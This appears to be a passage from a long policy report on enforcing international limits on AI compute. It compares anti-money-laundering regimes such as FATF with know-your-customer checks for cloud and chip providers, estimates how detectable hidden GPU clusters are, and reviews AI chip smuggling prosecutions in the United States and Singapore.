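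Pol's critique seems right about confiscation and unproven about deterrence. The distinction matters less for AI, because a limit on training might fail altogether if it let even one large run through, whereas an anti-money-laundering system that leaves 99% of criminal money untouched may still be useful if it makes crime less profitable.

### What poorer countries lose

Countries on the lists tend to be poorer than average, so much of the harm falls on their citizens when banks withdraw. In a 2014 International Chamber of Commerce survey of 298 banks, 31% said they had ended relationships because of compliance costs. In a World Bank survey, more than 60% of large international banks named the cost of checking customers as a cause of the decline in correspondent accounts. These surveys concern anti-laundering rules in general, and the lists account for only part of the burden.

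Migrants who send money home are especially exposed to de-risking. Many use small transfer companies, which need bank accounts to operate, and banks in the United States, Britain and Australia closed a large number of these accounts. Australia's financial intelligence agency found that transfers from Australia to Somalia and five Asian countries fell in 2014 and 2015, and attributed the fall to de-risking. Charities have also reported trouble sending money to countries in crisis. When a transfer company loses its account, its customers may turn to informal couriers, whose payments are much harder for the police to trace.

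Grey-listed countries may also receive less aid. Lagarda and Verastegui cite work by De Koker and others that links grey-listing to less official aid and less lending by international institutions, but Case-Ruchala and Nance found no effect on World Bank assistance.

FATF has accepted part of the criticism. Under criteria it announced in 2024, the new round concentrates on FATF members, high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. The least developed countries can get two years of observation, and FATF will normally pursue them only if it thinks they pose a significant risk. Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen are still on the grey list, and their governments can probably do little quickly to persuade foreign banks that they have money laundering under control.

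### Russia

FATF's pressure once worked on Russia. FATF put the country on its first blacklist in 2000. Within two years Russia had passed a law against money laundering and set up an agency to analyse suspicious transactions, and FATF took it off the list. Russia joined FATF in 2003 and got fairly good marks in its 2019 evaluation.

FATF suspended Russia's membership on February 24, 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and still lists it as suspended. Russia may not take part in FATF's meetings or decisions, but it must still apply FATF's standards and remains a member of the regional body for Eurasia. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, but FATF has not done so. Russia was also not among the 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June 2026.

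FATF's procedure partly explains why it has not listed Russia. FATF lists countries for weak defences against illicit money, and a government can have competent bank supervisors while it invades a neighbour or helps its own companies evade sanctions. Listing also requires consensus, and China and India, which have kept up a large trade with Russia, could each block it.

The European Commission did not need their consent, and in December 2025 it decided to add Russia to the EU's own high-risk list, which obliges European banks to make extra checks on business with the country. This probably has little practical effect, because the largest Russian banks were already under European and American sanctions.

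## Could chip makers and cloud companies play the part that banks play?

Two proposals from 2023 would apply anti-money-laundering methods to AI. One would assess whole countries, as FATF does, and the other would have cloud companies check their customers, as banks do.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Its assessors would check whether a country had adopted common safety rules and whether its regulator could enforce them. FATF's evaluators assess countries in much the same way.

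Under the proposed rules, each country would require licences for models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre that sold computing time to an unlicensed developer could lose its licence. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies.

Certified countries would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries and would ban imports of their AI-dependent products. Similarly, American regulators can already bar a country's airlines if its aviation authority falls short of international standards.

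FATF mostly leaves governments and banks to decide how to treat a grey-listed country. Trager and colleagues suggest removing that discretion by making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept selling chips to uncertified states would lose its own certificate. This penalty would apply unless governments agreed to waive it, whereas they normally have to agree before they can punish a rule-breaker. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could unravel if one very large market left.

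The ban on exports looks more practical than the ban on imports, because customs officers can recognise a server full of AI chips but can't tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a car. The proposal also leaves out military and intelligence AI, so a government could continue a forbidden project by moving it into the defence ministry.

### Checking who rents the chips

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that American cloud companies identify their largest customers and the people who ultimately own them, keep records, and report suspicious cases to the government. The checks would begin at roughly the amount of compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

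A cloud company bills customers by the chip-hour, so it already has the main figure it needs to monitor a compute limit. If a government set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP (about 700,000 H100-hours), the company could flag an account at 350,000 hours (50%) and again at 560,000 (80%), and demand identity documents before the customer went further. It would not have to read anyone's code or data. If the customer refused, the company could switch off the chips. A government that sought a billing record through a mutual legal assistance request might wait ten months for it.

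Customers could try to stay under the threshold. After American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split theirs into smaller ones. An AI developer could divide a training run among several cloud companies. This is harder than dividing cash, because the run's chips constantly exchange data and work best in a single large cluster. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies compare records to catch customers who do this, but competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other.

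A cloud company cannot tell from chip-hours alone whether a customer is training a new model or running an old one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested this software on customers who are trying to disguise their work.

The history of bank reporting suggests that companies will not do this work unless regulators punish those that don't. American regulators barely enforced the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

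Egan and Heim expected their scheme to cost far less than bank checks because only a handful of models had used as much compute as GPT-4 when they wrote. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, so that advantage is already shrinking.

### What governments have done since 2023

No government has set up the certifying organization. The nearest American equivalent was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into groups with different access to American chips, based more on their relations with Washington than on how well they regulated AI. The Trump administration abandoned it that May. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

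Customer checks came closer to becoming law. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and find out whether they were training AI models (Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements*, 2024). A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of the proposal. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to the AGORA database of AI laws (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*).

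American law therefore treats selling a chip and renting one out differently. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip can generally rent the same chip in a data centre in Southeast Asia, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains. But according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, a supplier may need a licence if it knows that the customer will train models for a company headquartered in China, and the Commerce Department treats signs of this as a red flag.

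The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let the department regulate remote access as well (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate had not voted on its version by late July. A brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. If the bill passes, the department will still have to decide which customers and chips to cover.

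Researchers have shifted their attention from customers to hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping customer checks but adding a global register of chip supply and limits on production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying an international agreement. Seven of them include a registry of chip locations, and only two include customer checks by cloud companies.

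### How few companies there are

The world has thousands of banks, and criminals can look for a careless one. The companies behind advanced AI chips are far fewer.

| Gatekeeper | How concentrated | What it can observe | Who could punish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the most advanced chip-making machines | One company, ASML | Which factories have its machines | The Netherlands |
| Chip fabrication and advanced packaging | TSMC dominates both | How many chips it makes, and for which designer | Taiwan |
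| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Which companies buy the memory | South Korea, the United States |
| AI chip designers | Four use over 90% of the packaging and memory | The first buyer, but often not the final user | The United States |
| Owners of large data centres | Five American companies own 71% of AI compute | Who rents the chips, how many and for how long | The United States and the countries that host the data centres |

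The United States can also reach many of the foreign companies, because its export controls cover some goods made abroad with American technology.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, by value. Packaging here means TSMC's process for joining a processor and its memory in one unit. The same four companies used only about 12% of advanced processor production, because the factories that make AI processors also make chips for phones and laptops. An inspector counting AI chips would therefore do better to watch the memory and packaging plants, where nearly all the output is for AI.

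Ownership of the finished chips is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic do not own most of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a few cloud companies could stop them from training models.

Banks rarely launder money for themselves, but Google and Meta train large models on their own chips. Customer checks would not cover that training, because it involves no customer. Amazon and Microsoft rent chips to AI developers in which they have invested billions of dollars, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Enforcing an AI limit would require outside inspectors for these companies, however carefully they checked everyone else.

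### What they gain by looking away

Banks often drop customers who aren't worth the cost of checking, but chip sellers are more likely to accept buyers they should refuse. At 2025 prices, an order for 10,000 H100s was worth about $300 million, and few sales managers would turn that down over a vague suspicion. The temptation is weaker during a shortage, because a seller who refuses one buyer can probably find another. Memory, packaging and advanced processors have all been scarce since 2023.

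A cloud company has less to gain from a single illegal run. At $2 per chip-hour, the 700,000 chip-hours needed for 10^24 FLOP would bring in about $1.4 million. The maximum fine under the British bill would be more than ten times that. A large company would be foolish to take that risk knowingly, but it might still prefer not to ask its customers many questions.

Nvidia's recent troubles show why it matters what the law requires a company to find out. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, as Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Huang believed the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers, and said of the final users, "obviously they're not my customers".

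Megaspeed, a cloud firm based in Singapore, is one company under scrutiny. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, a month after Commerce Department investigators asked for the sales records. Nvidia says it acted voluntarily and never received a formal warning (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not know or could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or how many chips it had sold the firm.

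A bank that could not explain how it had checked a major customer would probably face penalties for that alone. American exporters must not ignore warning signs, but otherwise they have no general duty to find out who will eventually use their goods. California's attorney general has issued a civil subpoena to Nvidia, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Faces Lawmakers Over China Chip Smuggling* (2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. If chip makers are to act as gatekeepers, lawmakers will probably have to make it an offence to skip customer checks, as they did for banks.

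### What happens after the sale

A money launderer needs a bank for every transfer, so a bank that misses the first suspicious payment may catch the tenth, but a chip buyer needs the seller only once. Egan and Heim point out that an exporter can't take a chip back or control what the buyer does with it. The buyer could use it for dozens of training runs before it breaks.

Renting out computing power is much closer to banking. The cloud company supplies it hour by hour and can stop at any time, just as a bank can freeze an account. For this reason, Egan and Heim preferred supervised renting to a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers. A ban might push those customers towards hardware that no American company could monitor or switch off.

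Engineers could give chip makers some influence over chips they have already sold. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way of checking whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden country. Checks could include inspections, statements from the owner, or signals from the chip showing roughly where it is. Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

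Nvidia has since told senators it has developed and deployed a tracking technology called Fleet Intelligence. Huang warned that some customers and countries might not accept it. In November 2026 congressional negotiators were considering the Chip Security Act for the annual defence bill. The version a House committee passed in March would give the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In a blog post titled *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections. The objection seems sound, because owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare.

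Location tracking would show that a chip had moved to a prohibited country, but not that it was training a forbidden model in a permitted one. Detecting or preventing such training would require chips with built-in meters that count their operations, or locks that stop them unless the owner renews a licence. Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. Cloud companies already keep billing records, and Ansari thinks that customer checks need little new technology.

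### Finding chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that chips in monitored facilities are used according to the rules, make sure that new chips go only to such facilities, and find existing chips that their owners have hidden.

They think inspectors could manage the first two even if dangerous models came to need much less compute. Inspectors in a monitored facility can use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work, and can cut the power if they still have doubts. Governments can follow new chips from a small number of factories, or halt production if tracking fails. Secret factories might become feasible one day, but they would be larger and easier to find than secret data centres.

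Inspectors have no such last resort for hidden chips, since they can't cut the power to a building they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips could be missing:

| Frontier AI chips | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide total | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to a specific owner | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
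| Other owners, including unknown ones | 3.36 million | 17% |

Investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had identified facilities holding only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips. It searched only for very large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency could presumably find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the remainder to an owner, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s would be enough to build a thousand clusters, each able to reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

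The chance of finding a cluster depends heavily on its size. The last column of this table uses the same assumptions as the 29-day run.

| H100s in one place | Approximate power | Chance of detection | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to hide, but not impossible | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Satellites can usually find it if nobody is hiding it | Under 3 days |
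| 1,000 | 1 MW | Looks much like other commercial buildings | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive features | About 290 days |

Large data centres stand out in satellite images mainly because of their cooling equipment. Smaller ones use the same kind of equipment as hospitals and hotels, and there are many more buildings to check. Researchers estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Power records are not much help either, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as a 100-chip cluster. So as the compute needed for a violation falls, hidden capacity is the first of the three problems that inspectors can no longer solve.

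The evidence for a detection limit at 10 megawatts is thin. In the only study behind it, an image classifier recognised every data centre in the sample above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are far too few to establish where detection fails, and governments have better satellites than the public does. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that an owner who took care might be able to hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s.

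Even so, the lowest proposed thresholds may be hard to enforce. In six months, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. A cluster of 10,000, which satellites have a reasonable chance of finding, could reach about 6 × 10^25. So a state relying on satellites alone could not expect to enforce a ceiling much below 6 × 10^25 FLOP. To enforce a lower one, it would also need sales records, informants and help from the companies that supplied the chips.

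Inspectors' search for chips would gradually get easier if every new chip went into a monitored facility. They would only have to find chips sold before the agreement began, and these would slowly wear out. The start of an agreement is therefore the most dangerous period, and every year of untracked sales before then adds to the chips that inspectors may have to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether enforcement is technically possible, and they accept that legal, commercial or sovereignty problems may cause it to fail sooner. For example, an inspector needs another country's permission to enter a suspicious building there, although a satellite can photograph it without permission. They also leave out what governments would do about a violation, how the United States and China would check each other's inspectors, and whether people could use ordinary graphics cards instead of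 specialised AI chips.

### How long the gatekeepers will matter

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

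At that rate, compute needs fall tenfold in about 27 months. A model that takes 10,000 H100s to train today would take 1,000 in early 2029, too few for satellites to detect reliably, and 100 in mid-2031. Built-in meters seem likely to arrive later than that. The shortest time to develop and spread them, in the estimate that Ansari reports, is five and a half years. Compute needs would fall about 300-fold in that time, so the original 10,000-chip run would fit on about 30 chips.

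The decline may be slower for the small clusters that are hardest to find. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain came from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones. If so, a developer with 100 hidden chips would benefit less than average. Neither paper covers the most recent models, and AI systems could speed up the search for better methods.

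Governments could respond by lowering the threshold, as Al Ramiah and colleagues and several others recommend, but that would bring many more customers and buildings under supervision. Cloud companies would have to check universities and medium-sized businesses as well as a few famous laboratories, and the cost would start to resemble that of the checks banks run on their customers.

Chinese chip production threatens the gatekeepers in a different way, by giving buyers a supplier outside the reach of American law. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips, its leading model, in 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argued at the time that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit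 Huawei's production, which suggests that controls on memory still had some effect.

The Ascend 910C has roughly 80% of an H100's peak speed, so 600,000 of them would equal about 480,000 H100s. That is few compared with the world's 20.2 million chips, and export controls may well keep Chinese companies behind in a race to build the largest models. But they would be enough for 480 clusters that could each pass 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Western suppliers therefore can't enforce a low ceiling in China by refusing to sell. If China joined an agreement, Huawei and its manufacturers would have to become gatekeepers too, and only the Chinese government could make them do it.

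## What do the AI chip smuggling cases show?

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China. This is the longest cross-border test of any restriction on AI development, and prosecutors have described in some detail how people evade the controls. The test is imperfect because the controls cover hardware and not training, the United States wrote them alone, and China wants them to fail.

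### The rules since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export controls and investigates violations. An exporter needs a licence to send chips above certain performance limits to China, or to a company headquartered there, even if the company's data centre is in another country. Exporting without a required licence can bring up to 20 years in prison.

The limits have changed several times. The first rules were based on both a chip's processing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but were otherwise close to the banned A100 and H100. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed criterion, which brought the new models under control, and began requiring licences for about 40 more countries from which buyers might forward chips to China. Nvidia then designed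 the weaker H20. The government restricted that chip too in April 2025, but agreed in August to license it in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS said it would consider licences for the much more powerful H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal.

These changes can embarrass prosecutors. On December 8, 2025, prosecutors announced a case about smuggled H100s and H200s, and the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* described exports of such chips to China as "strictly prohibited". On the same day, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Exporting an H200 without a licence was still a crime, but a foreign judge asked to extradite somebody for it might have wondered how dangerous the chip was.

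### What American prosecutors allege

The largest case concerns Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accuse a co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, of conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion of chips and servers to China (Gerut, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, 2026). The alleged accomplices include Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a Supermicro sales manager in Taiwan. The servers allegedly went through Taiwan to a company in Southeast Asia, which repackaged them and sent them on to China. That company accounted for 5% of Supermicro's revenue from 2024 to 2025 (The Wire China, *Inside Job*, 2026).

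Liaw denies the charges (Bloomberg Government, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, April 2026). Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

In December 2026 prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao to the case. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) describes him as the head of an unnamed Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators diverted servers partly for customers of Megaspeed and for Megaspeed itself, the Singaporean cloud firm that Nvidia stopped supplying in 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The conspirators allegedly used dummy servers to satisfy American inspectors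 after the real ones had left for China, according to The Standard's *US indicts Megaspeed intermediary in Chinese Nvidia chip scam*. If so, inspections that count servers without switching them on do little to prevent smuggling.

The next largest case involves Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer, a small technology firm near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors say EarthMade bought the servers, named permitted customers in false documents and sent the goods through Malaysia and Singapore. They also say it received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*).

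One alleged EarthMade order was for 27 servers costing about $7.6 million in total, or $280,000 each. An AI server usually holds eight chips. If these servers did too, and the whole $300 million was spent on similar ones, EarthMade shipped roughly 8,500 chips. If those chips performed like H100s and ran in one cluster, they would reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty, in three and a half days.

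The other four cases are smaller:

- Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two Chinese nationals living near Los Angeles, allegedly exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*.
- Four people living in the United States allegedly sent chips from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand, as Fortune (2025) reported. They received more than $3.8 million from China, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*.
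- Alan Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, allegedly received more than $50 million from China and disguised the goods with false shipping papers. This is the H200 case from December 2025.
- A Chinese national and two Americans allegedly tried to buy servers from a Californian company in the names of Thai firms, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. The Daily Signal puts the attempted order at 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips.

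| Charges announced | Defendants | Alleged value | Alleged route | Where they were, and what has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Geng, Yang | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | California; one surrendered, one arrested |
| November 2025 | Ho, Raymond, Li, Chen | Over $3.8 million in payments | Malaysia and Thailand | Florida, Alabama and California; all arrested |
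| December 2025 | Hsu, Gong, Yuan | Over $50 million in payments | False papers, to China and Hong Kong | Texas, New York and Virginia; Hsu pleaded guilty |
| March 2026 | Liaw, Sun, Chang | About $2.5 billion | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Liaw and Sun arrested in the US; Chang at large when charged |
| March 2026 | Zheng, Kelly, English | $170 million (attempted order) | Thailand | Arrested or surrendered |
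| October 2026 | Lui | Over $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Arrested in California |
| December 2026 | Shao | Part of the Supermicro case | Partly on behalf of Megaspeed | Runs a company in China; charged |

Nearly everything in the table is an allegation. The clear exception is the case against Hsu and Hao Global, who pleaded guilty in October 2025, before prosecutors made it public.

The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gave a total of 17 defendants in six investigations on November 16. The table has 16 people charged by that date, so the seventeenth defendant may be Hao Global.

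### Who was within reach

Of the 17 people in the table, 15 had surrendered to American authorities or been arrested by them, nearly all in the United States. The arrests in the November 2025 case took place in Florida, Alabama and California, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Benlin Yuan lives in Canada, but agents arrested him in Virginia and so did not need Canada's help.

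The other two are Chang and Shao. Chang, a citizen of Taiwan, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China. No foreign state appears to have surrendered anyone in these cases.

The cases provide very little evidence about whether extradition would work for an AI offence, because prosecutors hardly needed it. They do show how useful it is to control a product that people have to buy from American companies. Smugglers wanted somebody in America to place the order, sign the forms and talk to the sales department, and that person was easy to arrest. A developer who breaks a training limit using chips already in another country wouldn't need an accomplice in America.

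The figure of 15 out of 17 also overstates how well the system works. Investigators find it easier to build a case against a firm in California than against a broker in Shenzhen, and they may not bother to charge people they have no hope of catching. The brokers who found the customers and the companies that installed the servers are mostly missing from the table.

### Why Singapore prosecuted

Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it has charged people over Nvidia servers under its own fraud law. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed*, explains that the country wants to protect its reputation as a trading hub and does not accept companies using fraud to get round foreign rules. The ministry says no other government asked it to investigate.

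In the main case, Singapore police say the accused lied to Dell, Supermicro and Asus about who would use the servers they bought, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). Police charged three men in February 2025 and a woman in April 2026. Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) reports that in July they added money laundering charges, took four companies to court and seized S$56 million in assets. They charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, in November, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Shi faces 41 charges over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The fraud offences carry up to 20 years in prison.

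One of the three men, Alan Wei, has pleaded not guilty, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Сінгапур висунув нові звинувачення у справі про шахрайство з чіпами Nvidia*. Singapore's prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia or the server makers of wrongdoing.

Where the restricted act is legal, prosecutors look for a lie they can charge instead. This approach kept the American case against Kim Dotcom alive but failed against Ian Norris. It works in the chip cases because server makers ask buyers to name the final user, so a smuggler has to deceive somebody, and deceiving a supplier to get goods is a crime almost everywhere. Prosecutors could enforce an AI limit the same way with little extra effort if chip sellers and cloud companies made every large customer sign a statement of what the chips were for. This would not help if the buyer told the truth and the seller went ahead anyway.

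### Two investigations of one company

The Megaspeed investigation is less encouraging because the two governments seem to have barely helped each other. Most of this timeline comes from their own statements.

| Date | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce Department opens an investigation | |
| February 2025 | | Police and customs open their own investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its sales records | |
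| June 24, 2025 | BIS agents inspect Megaspeed | Police learn of the American interest, interview Megaspeed's then chief executive, Alice Huang, and impound her passport |
| July 2025 | | Police ask American officials for help in getting Supermicro to cooperate |
| February 2026 | | Police find insufficient evidence against Huang and return her passport; she leaves that day |
| November 2026 | Justice Department says its criminal investigation continues | Ministry says it has received limited information or assistance on Supermicro |
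| December 2026 | Prosecutors charge Shao | |

The United States and Singapore each investigated Megaspeed for months before Singapore's police found out that the Americans were interested. American officials describe the June inspection as joint work with Singaporean law enforcement. Singapore calls it a voluntary check by BIS and says its police interviewed Huang as part of their own case.

Singapore's police were trying to find out whether servers declared for Malaysia had gone on to another country. They could not tell from papers filed in Singapore, so they needed records from the places the servers had come from and gone to. They asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several times after September 2025. By November 2026, 16 months after the first request, they had received little, according to *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information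 to police* (Koh, 2026).

Washington wanted the controls enforced, so it is odd that it gave so little help to Singapore, which does not even recognise them. American prosecutors may not have wanted to share evidence until they made public their own case against people at Supermicro, in March 2026. But that would not explain why Singapore was still complaining of limited help eight months later.

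A government can hold someone's passport for only so long without evidence. Singapore concluded it could not show that Huang had committed offences connected with the declarations. It gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning. Six other people are still under investigation, and none has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

The dispute became public as Singapore's digital minister was visiting Washington. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to keep talking about the case. Two days before the ministry's statement, Megaspeed was still not on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, according to *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (EconoTimes, 2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, so he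 no longer held that post when senators questioned him about smuggling in December.

### Malaysia's permits

Malaysia appears in at least three of the American cases. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin, tranship them or move them through the country. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them.

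Malaysia's government had good reason to act. The country has attracted billions of dollars of investment in data centres, all of which depend on American chips, and officials in Washington were then considering special limits on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. A Malaysian minister had also said that the United States wanted the country to watch Nvidia shipments closely. This looks like the effect of a FATF listing, in that nobody could order Malaysia to change its rules, but it stood to lose a great deal if it didn't.

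A permit only helps if somebody checks what happens afterwards. In the EarthMade case, prosecutors say an accomplice told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers sent to Kuala Lumpur had gone to a buyer based in China. So somebody did check, but only after the servers had gone.

### How much smuggling the cases miss

Prosecutions show only the smuggling that someone detected and that prosecutors thought they could prove. A rise in cases may therefore reflect more smuggling or more investigation.

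In the best-known estimate, published by the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025) put the number of advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because the estimate rests on news reports, traders' claims and assumptions about how much of the smuggling journalists discover.

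The American charges allow a rough check. Prosecutors allege about $2.9 billion in shipments, excluding the attempted Thai order, mostly between 2023 and 2025. At the price of EarthMade's servers, each smuggled chip cost about $35,000, including its share of the rest of the server.

| Chips smuggled per year | Value over three years | Share covered by the American charges |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About $1 billion | More than all of it |
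| 140,000 | About $15 billion | About 20% |
| 300,000 | About $32 billion | About 9% |

If the allegations are broadly true, the lowest estimate must be too low, because prosecutors have already found more smuggling than that. If the middle estimate is right, about four-fifths of the smuggling has led to no American charges. Both conclusions assume that 2024 was a typical year and that the servers in the Supermicro case reached China, which a court has not yet decided.

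The $2.9 billion also comes mostly from one investigation, the Supermicro case. Without it, the total would be around $400 million, and anyone using prosecutions to measure smuggling in early 2026 would have thought the problem quite small.

Legal sales were larger than smuggling, with Nvidia reporting about $17 billion in revenue from China, including Hong Kong, in the year to January 2025. At the middle estimate for 2024, the smuggled chips would be worth about $5 billion, a little under a third of that. But much of the legal trade was in chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with export rules, and some was in graphics cards for games, so the smuggled chips probably mattered more than their price suggests.

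BIS is small for this job. It has fewer than 600 staff, who also handle controls on aircraft parts, machine tools and everything else with a military use, for every country. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal 2025, not much more than EarthMade allegedly received from two Malaysian shippers in ten months. Congress raised it to $235 million for 2026. In 2025, a single BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia, which most of the alleged routes pass through.

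The agency has become tougher on the violators it does find. It said in a joint statement with the Justice Department that financial penalties in export control cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. That figure covers every kind of export, however, and could reflect a few very large settlements.

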